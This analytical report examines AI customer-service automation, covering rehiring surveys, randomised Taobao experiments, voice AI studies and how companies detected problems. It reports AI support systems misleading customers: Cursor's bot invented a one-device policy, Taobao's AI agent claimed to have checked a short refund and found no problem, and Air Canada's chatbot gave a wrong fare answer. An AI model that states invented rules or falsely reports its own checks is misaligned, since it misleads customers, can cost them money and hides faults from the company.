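| Robert Half, US | More than 2,000 hiring managers | 32% of those who had cut positions after adopting AI had restored them | Not in this figure |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of those who had cut positions after adopting AI had restored them | No, grouped with administration |
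| Careerminds, 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs | 68% had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles cut because of AI | No |
| SHL, 2026 | 2,036 workers in the US and Britain | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back | No |

Robert Half's 32% applies only to employers that had cut positions. But Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* states that "3 in 10 employers" had cut positions and restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers. If a quarter of all employers had made such cuts, an invented figure, the share of all employers would be only 8%, close to Gartner's result for customer service. In TechSpot's account of the research, finance had the highest rate of any department at 44%, followed by human resources at 35% and technology at 32%, while customer support was somewhat lower.

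Managers often had reasons for restoring jobs that had little to do with AI's performance. In Canada, 38% said business demand had increased, and the same share said AI needed more human oversight than expected. In the US, 39% cited higher demand, according to *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026). Managers could give several reasons, so some probably cited both demand and oversight. But hiring more agents to serve more customers doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was served badly.

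People also confuse regret with reversal. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders in 2025. Of the 39% who had cut jobs because of AI, 55% thought it had been the wrong decision. That is about 21% of all the leaders, though it is easy to misreport as "more than half of companies". HRTech Edge reports, from Orgvue's research, that 32% of organisations that cut jobs because they expected AI to save money later rehired staff.

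The Careerminds survey can't show how common reversals are, because it included only people whose organisations had recently made layoffs. Its report also overstates the losses. A heading gives 75% as the share of organisations where the cuts cost more than they saved, but in the figures underneath, 31% lost money and 42% broke even.

### Workers' answers and employers' records

SHL's result is implausibly high. In the American part of its survey, 19% of workers said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them to return. That would be about 30 million of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States. Hong cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers blamed AI for about 176,000 announced job cuts between January 2025 and October 2026. Employers don't announce every cut or always give the true reason, but that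 can hardly explain a 170-fold difference. Some respondents may have counted a change in their duties as being replaced, or answered an online survey carelessly. SHL also asked about invitations to return, which some workers may have refused.

Employment records give a much lower figure. Visier, which sells software for analysing workforces, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that about 5.3% of the laid-off employees in the data were eventually rehired by their former employer. The figure covers layoffs for any reason and leaves out companies that filled the old jobs with new people, so it doesn't measure AI reversals either. But it suggests that most laid-off employees don't return to their old employer.

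### Customers' willingness to use chatbots

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, including business customers, in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would give a chatbot a second chance after it had served them badly. This figure measures intentions, which can differ greatly from behaviour. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, but just 7% had used one in their latest contact with customer service. Part of that gap exists because some companies offered no chatbot. But people who say they will never use a chatbot again may also do so if the alternative is an hour on hold.

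Gartner (2026) reported in August that half of customers said companies' use of generative AI made their interactions easier, though 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person. The survey therefore doesn't show that customers reject AI as such. Customers were also about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. Use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, while use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. Companies also can't see what these outside tools tell their customers. If a general-purpose chatbot gives a passenger the wrong refund rule, the airline has no transcript of the conversation.

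Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, paid for a survey of 1,001 American adults. The company has an interest in showing that older systems frustrate people and better ones would not. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and 30.4% did not trust AI at all to handle a complex request. Yet 85% said they would be very or somewhat likely to use an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

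Being misunderstood by a bot was the most common top complaint, at 25.9%, ahead of long waits at 22.8%. That three-point gap is within the survey's sampling error, so waiting for a person may annoy people just as much. The article's headline also goes further than the survey, which asked people what would make them leave a company and didn't track whether they left.

### Cursor's invented policy

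Cursor makes a popular tool for writing software with AI. In April 2025, some of its users were being logged out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI that signed its emails "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new policy limiting each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where other customers complained and some said they were cancelling.

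Cursor replied there that customers could use several machines and that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot". It was also investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. Michael Truell, a co-founder, later apologised on the forum Hacker News. He said the company had refunded the user and would label AI-written support emails.

The false answer gave customers a reason to leave and hid a possible software fault by describing it as intended. If a customer had believed the email and quietly cancelled, the exchange would have looked like a contained contact, meaning one handled without a human agent. The public complaint worked because many users had the same problem and could compare their experiences, whereas someone with an unusual question about a single bill would have had nobody to compare with. Cursor kept using AI to answer support emails, so a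 survey about rehired agents would not have counted this episode.

### Salesforce's smaller support team

Salesforce sells business software, including an AI agent called Agentforce that it also uses to support its own customers. In August 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, CX Dive reported. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, reported that AI agents handled half of Salesforce's customer interactions and that support costs had fallen 17% since early 2025. Benioff also said satisfaction scores were about the same for AI and human agents.

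Salesforce later told reporters that it had moved hundreds of support employees to other departments and that, with fewer cases to handle, it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The fall of 4,000 therefore isn't a count of dismissals, although many headlines described it as 4,000 people losing their jobs to AI.

The workforce shrank by 44%, which should cut total wages by roughly 44% if everyone earns about the same, but reported total support costs fell by only 17%. The two figures may cover different periods, or spending on the AI may have offset part of the savings.

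Equal satisfaction scores are some evidence that customers didn't suffer, but the AI may have handled the easier questions. The same caveat applies to Klarna's claim that its AI was "on par" with people. Salesforce has a particular incentive to report good results because its own support department is an advertisement for Agentforce.

### Other deployments without a reported reversal

Other large cuts have attracted less attention than Klarna's. Sky, the British broadcaster, cut 2,000 contact centre roles in an AI-led restructuring, according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*. That figure doesn't show what happened to Sky's customers. Careerminds praises Tripadvisor for letting AI handle routine tasks so that people could concentrate on complicated ones, but gives no results.

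The absence of a reversal is weaker evidence that customers were well served than a check on how they fared, such as the expert review in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* or the complaint records of the telecommunications company that introduced voice AI.

The expert assessment covered only the weeks around a launch, so it can't show whether the agent stayed accurate as the company's rules changed. Engineers are also more likely to write a paper about a system that worked, and their employers are more likely to let them publish it.

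A company may have reason to keep an AI system even when the results are disappointing. In a separate Gartner survey of 1,303 senior leaders in various departments, only 24% of those in customer service could demonstrate positive financial returns across their uses of AI. The other 76% did not necessarily lose money, since some may not have measured the returns or may have invested recently. But far more organisations lack proof of a financial benefit than have rehired staff, so a company's decision to keep its AI is weak evidence that it works.

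### Which cases become public

News coverage favours reversals by well-known companies. Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* that it is "hard to know" how common reversals are. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told her that companies don't always publicise such changes, partly because shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. A company can also rehire under new job titles, or through an outside contractor, without announcing anything.

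News coverage can make failures look much more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies automate their customer support, and service gets worse at 300 of them. Reporters write about one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the other companies, because a chatbot that keeps working is rarely newsworthy. Readers would then see 30 failures and 7 successes, so failures would make up 81% of the published cases but only 30% of all cases.

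Software vendors, by contrast, publish stories about satisfied clients and have no reason to publish one about a client that cancelled. Adding these stories to the press reports doesn't produce a representative sample, because both leave out companies whose service changed little and failures that nobody outside the company noticed.

The famous cases also fit poorly into the surveys' categories. Klarna would probably count as having rehired, even though its chatbot took on more work. Commonwealth Bank might not, because it withdrew its job cuts before they took full effect. The documented harm at Air Canada was a wrong answer to one customer and involved no change in staffing. Press lists of reversals often add Ford, which hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short, but that case didn't involve customer service.

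To estimate how often automation harms customers, researchers would have to choose a group of companies before anyone knew the results, then follow their customers whether or not the companies changed their staffing. They would also need a comparison group, since service can get worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a sudden rise in demand.

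## What do field experiments find when AI handles or assists support chats?

When companies have tested AI in live support chats, it has usually made the chats faster and hardly changed how often customers returned with the same problem. Customers' ratings have risen in some tests and fallen in others. In two randomised experiments on Taobao, ratings fell when an AI agent handled chats itself and rose slightly when AI only suggested replies to human workers. Alibaba chose at random which workers got the AI, so these experiments have a comparison group, which Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's figures lack.

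### The AI agent on Taobao

Wang and colleagues studied 647 Taobao support workers in August 2024. For the first two weeks, none of them had the AI agent. On 15 August, Alibaba switched it on for 302 randomly chosen workers, while the other 345 kept answering every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from the whole month.

The AI agent received only chats about standardised problems, which the researchers call AI-eligible. It looked at the customer's orders and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked follow-up questions, and then followed the same written procedures as the human workers. A worker supervised each of these chats while also serving other customers. One program checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checked whether the customer had moved on to something the AI could not handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the worker,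 who could also take over at any time.

In one example, a customer who had paid 653 yuan for a product was refunded only 598. The AI apologised but said it had checked the refund and found no problem. The customer kept asking, and the chat went to a worker, who noticed that the refund request had left out a service fee and refunded the remaining 55 yuan. If the customer had believed the AI, they would have lost that money, and the chat would have counted as contained.

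The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare how the two groups' results changed after 15 August. Workers without AI also received AI-eligible chats but answered them personally, so the comparison covers the same kinds of problem.

| Effect of the AI agent | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
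| Repeat contacts within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |

A fall of 0.412 is large, the same as if about one in ten customers had given a rating of one instead of five.

The analysis by day does not rule out an increase in repeat contacts. Its estimate for AI-eligible chats has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. The researchers' analysis by hour gave almost the same estimate, 2.5 points, but with statistical significance. A rise of that size would mean one more customer contacting support again for every 40 chats.

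Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the experiment ended. No one could yet calculate the final repeat contact rate, because repeat contacts from customers who had chatted on 31 August would still count for most of a week.

### How the average hid the drop

A manager who saw only the results for all chats would have concluded that the AI saved time without hurting satisfaction. The overall effect on ratings is roughly the average of the effects on the two types of chat, weighted by their shares:

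0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = +0.062

This is close to the estimate of 0.055. It differs slightly because the researchers first averaged the ratings for each worker and day. Ratings fell in the AI-eligible chats by more than four times as much as they rose in the others, but there were so few AI-eligible chats that they lowered the average by only 0.024 points.

Even if the other chats had not improved, the drop would not have been detectable in the average. The overall effect would have been about −0.024, smaller in magnitude than the estimate's standard error of 0.033, so a month of data from 680,676 chats was not enough to distinguish a change that small from chance.

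The drop would become visible in the overall average if the AI handled more of the chats. If the effects per chat stayed the same, the overall change in ratings would be zero when AI-eligible chats made up 18% of the total and −0.16 when they made up half. The effects would probably change, because the additional chats might be harder for the AI and a newer model might handle them better. But even if average ratings don't fall during a pilot, a company can't assume they won't fall when it expands the AI's use.

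Customers in the other 94% of chats benefited. Workers with AI spent about six seconds less away from each of these chats, compared with an average of 213 seconds, and switched to other conversations slightly less often. They handled as many chats at once as before, but the AI did part of the work in some of them. Some human attention therefore shifted from customers with standardised problems to everyone else, who gained a little.

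### What happened when people took over

Wang and colleagues examined how 11,069 of the AI's chats ended. The AI finished 35% of them alone. Workers took over the rest, usually because a monitoring program had transferred the chat.

To estimate the effect on each group, the researchers matched every chat with one that a worker without AI had handled from the start. The matched chats involved similar problems, customers and workers, and the customers' first messages showed similar urgency and annoyance.

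The paper gives the changes in duration as percentages, but they are really changes in the logarithm of duration. For small effects the two are nearly the same. For large ones they are not: a change of −0.646 in the logarithm means that duration fell by 1 − e^−0.646, or 48%, and not by the 64.6% stated in the paper. The table shows the converted figures. (The 16.8% reduction for all AI-eligible chats becomes 15.5%.)

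| How the AI's chat ended | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation: a program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
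| A worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

All the time saved came from chats the AI finished alone. Every kind of human takeover made the chat longer than if a person had handled it from the start.

Those fast chats also account for most of the fall in ratings. Weighting each group's effect by its share of chats gives a combined fall of about 0.45 points, of which the chats without a takeover contribute 0.30. Emotional escalations had the worst ratings but were rare, so they contribute only 0.08. A containment metric counts the 35% of chats without a takeover as successes and the technical escalations as failures, even though customers in the technical escalations were as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout.

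Repeat contacts did not increase, so Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated in these chats. They may be right, but the repeat contact rate misses customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. Nobody in the study checked whether the answers were correct, whereas experts checked the support agent's answers in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*.

The AI completed a fairly narrow range of problems alone. Payment questions made up 73% of these chats and 41% of the technical escalations, while after-sales problems, such as returns, made up 3% and 20%, respectively. Customers rated the AI clearly lower than human workers, even though the questions it completed alone were easier.

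### Why late takeovers went badly

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the conversation, after customers had become frustrated. Judging by the paper's averages, the AI and the customer had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages by then, compared with three or four before other kinds of takeover. The worker then had to calm the customer down as well as solve the original problem.

Workers also sent fewer messages in these chats after taking over, averaging 8.9 compared with about 10 in the other two groups. Based on a language model's grading of the transcripts, they asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took the initiative less often. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and so made less effort, which psychologists call learned helplessness.

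However, the difference in effort is fairly small. Workers sent about 10% fewer messages, which seems unlikely to have lowered ratings by almost a full point on its own. The researchers also point out that workers contributed only 43% of the rounds in emotional escalations, against 60% or more in other escalations, but much of that gap exists because the AI had already used so many rounds before the workers joined.

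The way Alibaba paid its workers may also help explain both the weak effort after late takeovers and the better ratings in other chats, although the researchers did not test this. The workers were gig workers paid per chat. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied this pay by a bonus that depended on quality. For AI-eligible chats, it paid by volume, whether the AI or the worker did the work, and the paper mentions no quality bonus. If there was none, workers earned no more for stepping in to help an angry customer than for letting the AI finish, and could earn more by concentrating on ordinary chats, where good service raised their pay.

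When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they did so earlier and with better results than in emotional escalations. Repeat contacts may even have fallen. This does not prove that taking over earlier causes better results, because nobody randomised the timing, and workers may have chosen chats they thought they could fix.

Selection also affects the results for emotional escalations, which by definition were chats that had gone wrong. The matched chats began in a similar way, but many presumably went well, so the comparison partly measures the difference between bad conversations and average ones. Some of these customers might have become angry with a human worker too. For the chats that the AI finished alone, selection should bias the comparison in the AI's favor, because the programs had detected no serious trouble in them. Their ratings were still 0.858 points lower.

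Ratings add further uncertainty because customers rated only 17% of all chats. In the matched data, they rated 23% of emotional escalations and their comparison chats, and between 15% and 17% of chats in the other groups. Frustrated customers may have been more likely to leave a rating, which would make the fall in ratings look larger than it was for the group as a whole.

Alibaba could assign a separate team to supervise the AI, which might notice frustration sooner. But that team would deal mostly with angry customers and could gradually become less familiar with ordinary support work. The company would also lose the improvement in other chats, which depended on the same people doing both jobs. A better monitoring program might detect trouble early enough to avoid this tradeoff. The language model dates from 2024, and a current one might frustrate fewer customers.

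### AI that advises a human agent

Earlier that year, Alibaba had tested AI that assisted human agents instead of writing to customers directly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The AI showed the agent a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, and the agent could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

The experiment involved 5,940 agents with less than a year of experience who handled after-sales problems such as returns and refunds. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of them had access to the suggestions. The data cover those four weeks and the four weeks before, and include 2.56 million chats and about 389,000 ratings.

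| | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Duration of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were one or two | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The two columns differ because agents with access used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate the effect of use, the researchers compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, then divided the difference by the increase in use. Comparing chats where agents used a suggestion with chats where they didn't would be misleading, since weaker agents used the AI more and busy agents used it less. For ratings, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of use is 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184. This method assumes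 that access made no difference to agents who ignored the suggestions. In support of this, the researchers found no significant effect among agents who never used them.

Before the experiment, 39% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. Access to the AI had no detectable effect on this rate, and the estimate is much more precise than the one from the AI agent experiment. The standard error of 0.2 percentage points practically rules out an effect larger than about 0.4 points in either direction.

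Customers whose agents had AI were a little happier with the conversation but just as likely to need another one. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's rules did not change. An agent with AI could understand a refund problem sooner and explain the options better, but could not offer a refund the rules did not allow.

Customers had slightly less to do. With AI, they wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the agent had written. Agents replied 5.5% faster over the whole chat. They also replied faster in the final stage, when the AI was no longer making suggestions. They spent as much time typing as before, which suggests that they did not reply faster by making less effort.

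*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support to businesses and found larger gains in speed. The company introduced its AI assistant gradually rather than to randomly chosen agents. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour, equivalent to about 13% less time per issue. Less skilled agents gained the most. According to Ni and colleagues, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little on average.

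Technical problems take longer and vary more than refunds, so an assistant probably had more to speed up. Issues resolved per hour is a better measure than chats closed per hour, as long as the company doesn't count every ended conversation as resolved.

### Did AI make the best agents worse?

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found small declines in quality among the most skilled agents. Ni and colleagues report a larger decline. They divided agents into five equal groups by their ratings before the experiment. Access to AI raised the ratings of the lowest-rated group by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated group by 0.28. Repeat contacts in the highest-rated group also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

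Ni and colleagues think the AI disrupted how the best agents divided their time. Agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used AI, they spent about 27% longer in other chats before returning to a customer, though the evidence for this figure is weak. Their replies became 9% slower, mainly late in the chat. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes, which could mean that agents had closed chats too early or left questions unanswered.

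The researchers considered several other explanations. The best agents did not receive noticeably different problems or less accurate diagnoses, and they did not handle more chats at once than similar agents without AI. They also did not rely on the AI too much, since they used it in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest group.

Regression to the mean may account for part of the pattern. An agent who happens to get many angry customers one month will probably have better ratings the next, with or without AI, and an agent who has been lucky will probably have worse ones. Comparing each group with agents of the same rank who had no AI would remove this effect, but the paper's statistical model does not list a separate change over time for each group. The ratings of the weakest agents with AI rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the model attributes a gain of 0.81 to the AI.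 If the model had removed regression to the mean, the weakest agents without AI must have hardly improved, which would be surprising.

The average effects for all agents don't have this problem, because access was assigned at random. The evidence that AI helps the average new agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the best ones. A company would still be wise to check its best agents' results separately, since they are a minority and a decline among them would not show in the average, just as the AI agent's poor ratings did not.

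### When do speed and quality move together?

Agents on Taobao who had AI suggestions gave faster and better service, but experiments with voice systems show that customers can also benefit from slower service. In the voice AI study by Lingli Wang and colleagues, complaints fell even though callers at first spent longer with the machine. The improvement was largest among older customers, women and people who had often used the old telephone menu.

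The temporary rise in requests for a human agent is less certain. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, an earlier version of the same research by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reported no significant increase. Both versions found fewer complaints, so the benefit to customers seems more robust than the effect on containment.

Li and Liu (2021), in *Does Voice-based AI Improve Call Center Operational Performance?*, also found that calls became longer after a telecommunications company introduced voice AI. The number of calls per day did not change significantly, so the longer calls did not reduce later ones, but there was also no sign that many more customers were calling back because the AI had failed to help them.

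Across the experiments, every combination of speed and customer reaction occurred:

| | Customers reacted better | Customers reacted worse |
|---|---|---|
| Faster service | AI suggestions for new agents on Taobao | Chats that Taobao's AI agent finished alone |
| Slower service | Voice AI at a telecommunications company | Taobao chats that a worker took over after the customer became frustrated |

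Chat duration alone is therefore a poor guide to quality, and how the time was saved seems to matter more. If an agent finds the right reply faster, the customer waits less and loses nothing. But a chat can be shorter or cheaper and still be worse if the time was saved by removing the human agent or shifting the agent's attention to another customer.

An experiment at another company fits this explanation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas followed 138 agents through more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, but they also sent more messages, with more empathy, information and solutions. Customers' sentiment improved, and the AI helped new agents as much as nearly five months of experience would have.

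The company gave agents access to the AI on different dates, starting in January 2021, and all had it by the end of the study. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* show that an agent's experience, workload and speed did not predict when the agent got access, as expected if the order was random. The improvement in sentiment was clear for agents with fewer than 190 days of experience, but not statistically significant for the others. The system predated ChatGPT, so AI did not need to be very advanced to help a new agent write a reply.

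The researchers judged customers' sentiment from their messages, which has the same weakness as a survey taken right after the chat. Results for different kinds of request suggest that the AI mostly improved the conversation. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive when agents with AI asked about their reasons and suggested alternatives. That is good for the company, but it is unclear whether customers who had decided to leave were better off staying. Customers who complained again about a recurring problem, such as late deliveries, hardly felt better. Agents could reply to them faster and more kindly but could not fix the delivery system.

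Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that AI assistance improved the mood of agents at a meal delivery company who worked only in chat. The mood of agents who also worked in other channels got worse, apparently because their work in those channels now compared badly with AI-assisted chat. A company that measured only its chat channel would miss this effect.

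When a chatbot had failed before the agent joined, customers who got very fast replies suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and a longer delay improved their sentiment. Agents seem to have been cautious after a chatbot had misunderstood the customer, as they were 1.8 percentage points less likely to use the AI's suggestions word for word. Rewarding agents for quick replies would discourage the slower ones that helped these customers trust them.

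## How did organisations notice the gap, and how long did it take?

In the cases described so far, people usually noticed the problem before it showed up in a headline metric. The detection lag, meaning the time from a stated starting event to the organisation's acknowledgement of a problem, ranged from about three days at Cursor to fourteen months at Klarna, but these figures depend heavily on the dates chosen. The evidence is more detailed for US government phone lines, because auditors have compared two agencies' official figures with records of all their calls.

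### Five cases compared

| Case | Starting event | First outside contradiction | Acknowledgement | Remedy | Detection lag | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | 27 February 2024: press release about the chatbot | 29 February 2024: Orosz's test | 8 May 2025: chief executive says quality fell | Pilot with two new agents | 14 months | Apparently the chief executive |
| Commonwealth Bank | 28 July 2025: job cuts become public | By early August 2025: staff report rising calls | 21 August 2025: bank admits an error | Bank keeps the 45 jobs | 24 days | Staff and their union |
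| Air Canada | 11 November 2022: chatbot's wrong answer | 5 February 2023: customer sends a screenshot | 8 February 2023: employee admits "misleading words" | Compensation, after the ruling of 14 February 2024 | 3 months to the admission, 15 to the ruling | The customer |
| Cursor | 14 April 2025: bot's invented policy | Within days: posts on Reddit and Hacker News | By 17 April 2025: company apologises | Refund, and labels on AI emails | About 3 days | Customers |
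| Alibaba | 15 August 2024: AI agent switched on for some workers | None known | May 2026: paper reports lower ratings | None known | 17 days of testing, then 20 months to the paper | Researchers |

*Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (Creative Collaboration, 2025), published on Thursday 17 April, dates the Cursor user's exchange with the bot to Monday 14 April.

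In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024), Orosz contradicts Klarna only mildly. Orosz describes trying for 15 minutes to make the chatbot say something false, without success. It always answered within 20 seconds. Orosz doubted that the chatbot was revolutionary but did not question its accuracy.

### Why the lags are hard to compare

The starting events are a press release, an announcement of job cuts, two wrong answers and the beginning of an experiment. The organisations also acknowledged different things: Klarna's chief executive spoke about service quality, Commonwealth Bank about its staffing needs, and an Air Canada employee about a single answer.

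Even within one case, the lag can vary widely depending on which dates are used. Air Canada's lag is 3 days if it starts when Moffatt sent the screenshot, 89 days if it starts with the chat, and 460 days if only the tribunal's decision counts as the end. Commonwealth Bank took 24 days from the news of the job cuts, but up to twelve weeks from the launch of its voice bot in June. For Klarna, Fisher dates the change of direction to the post on X in February 2025, which would shorten the lag to 12 months. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that Klarna was not retreating from AI, so whether he ever acknowledged a problem with the chatbot is debatable.

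The date when customers began to get worse service is usually unknown. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same wrong answer for months before Moffatt asked about bereavement fares. Other Cursor users may have received the invented policy by email and believed it. Siemiatkowski did not say when quality at Klarna began to fall. A bot's launch date is only the earliest date it could have harmed anyone, because an answer that was correct at launch can become wrong when the company changes a rule.

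The published cases are also biased because they leave out problems that nobody has found yet, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose service gets worse at ten companies, and four of them notice after 1, 2, 3 and 14 months. The average known lag is 5 months. If the other six have gone two years without noticing, the average for all ten will be at least 16.4 months.

### What front-line staff can see

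Agents hear what the bot told customers before transferring them, and they may notice that more callers are making contact for a second time. They can also notice changes that contradict management's claims, as agents at Commonwealth Bank did within weeks. The agents' best evidence was that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls. An agent's impression of their own workload would have been weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, where customers' calls rose 2%, the bot would have limited each agent's increase to about two calls a week, from 146 to 148.

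But staff don't hear from customers who gave up on the bot or believed a wrong answer. They also need the company's data to tell whether their experience is typical, and the union said Commonwealth Bank refused to be open about its call volumes.

The Finance Sector Union asked members whose workloads had increased to share their stories for its dispute with the bank. This was sensible preparation for a hearing, but members with lighter workloads had little reason to reply, so the stories could not show how common the increase was. Staff whose jobs are at risk also have an interest in showing that a bot has failed, as do the managers who bought it in showing that it works.

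Unlike individual agents, the union could take the bank to a tribunal, and the next hearing gave the bank a deadline to defend its figures or withdraw the cuts. Agents who work for an outside firm, or as gig workers like those on Taobao, may notice the same problems but have no one who can press the company for an answer.

### Public posts and private disputes

Cursor responded quickly to public posts. Its customers are programmers and often read the same forums, and the company had an unusually strong reason to hurry because people were publicly threatening to leave.

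Posts like these can prove that an error happened but not how often. Fortune mentioned reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, and *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm linked to AI, also lists cancellations that "reportedly" happened, but neither gives a number. People are also more likely to post about errors that fit in a sentence or a screenshot, and a customer with a complicated insurance claim might not want to publish the details.

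Formal disputes can uncover more complicated errors, since someone has to compare the bot's answer with the company's rules. At Air Canada, an employee did this within three days of Moffatt sending a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline could presumably have found the error much earlier by checking the chatbot's answers against its own policy page.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's report on bank chatbots

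A regulator that collects complaints can compare problems across many companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that protects customers of banks and other financial firms, did this in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. The report found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots. About 98 million people, or 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022.

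The bureau argued that chatbots could help with basic questions but became less effective as problems grew more complex. Its complaints included these:

- A customer whose credit card payment was due that day was sent "in circles" by the virtual assistant. The customer could not reach anyone to pay the bill, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record.
- Someone received a debt collection notice for money they did not owe. The online chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account.
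- A customer was twice promised that a disputed payment would be credited within 48 hours. The first promise came to nothing because no one had opened a dispute, and the second had also failed by the time the customer complained.

The person with the debt notice was not a customer of the company, so a survey of its customers would not have included them. The bureau calls such experiences "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human.

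The costs can also fall on people who don't receive the savings. The bureau cites an estimate that chatbots save $8 billion a year, or about $0.70 per interaction. A hypothetical $30 late fee for the customer with the credit card would equal the savings from about 43 interactions.

The report has several weaknesses as evidence about AI. It quotes complaints but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show what share of chatbot users had trouble. The customer with the disputed payment wrote about chatting with three "agents", who may have been people. The bureau discusses chatbots together with "highly scripted representatives", and a person following a rigid script can fail in much the same way. The bureau based its warning about false answers from language models on studies of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not on tests of banks' own systems.

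The report is research that reminds banks that existing consumer law applies to their chatbots, and it creates no new duties. It was still on the bureau's website in July 2026, with no clear sign that the bureau had updated or withdrawn it. Because much of the industry still used simple chatbots with preset replies in 2023, the report is better evidence of how a bank chatbot can fail than of how often today's systems fail.

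### Why lost customers are a slow signal

When a bot drives customers away, the company can find it hard to notice, because customers also leave for many other reasons.

Suppose a company has a million customers, of whom 20,000 leave in an ordinary month. A new bot fails 5,000 customers a month, and one in ten of them leaves as a result. Total departures rise by 500, to 20,500, and the monthly rate goes from 2% to 2.05%.

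If the number of departures normally varies by about 1,000 (one standard deviation), one month's figures will not reveal the increase. Averaging over n months reduces the uncertainty to 1,000/√n. For the extra 500 to be twice the uncertainty, a common threshold for ruling out chance, the company needs

500 = 2 × 1,000/√n, so n = 16.

After those 16 months, the company would have lost 8,000 customers because of the bot. The calculation also assumes the company knows its normal rate exactly and that nothing else changes, such as its prices or a competitor's offer. If customers have annual contracts, many will leave months after the bot failed them, which delays the signal further.

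Among the 5,000 customers whom the bot fails each month, departures rise from 100 to 600. This increase would be obvious in the first month if the company knew who those customers were, but a company that counts every contained chat as a success has not identified them.

### What executives notice

Executives can combine information from every department and change a policy immediately. Siemiatkowski's remarks about Klarna seem to have come from this kind of overall judgement, since he didn't cite a metric that had got worse. He also explained the importance of human contact "from a brand perspective". Fisher noted that Siemiatkowski's comment about lower quality seemed to contradict Klarna's earlier figures, which showed faster answers and steady satisfaction. Siemiatkowski may also have changed his view of what customers wanted.

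Executives may also pay most attention to the customers who bring in the most money. A software engineer who worked at Citibank around 2008 told Orosz that a team there automated 95% of phone support requests over two years with a telephone menu, and that the bank closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico. The bank then realised that the menu annoyed callers and might drive away its most valuable customers, so it connected those customers directly to a person and left everyone else with the menu.

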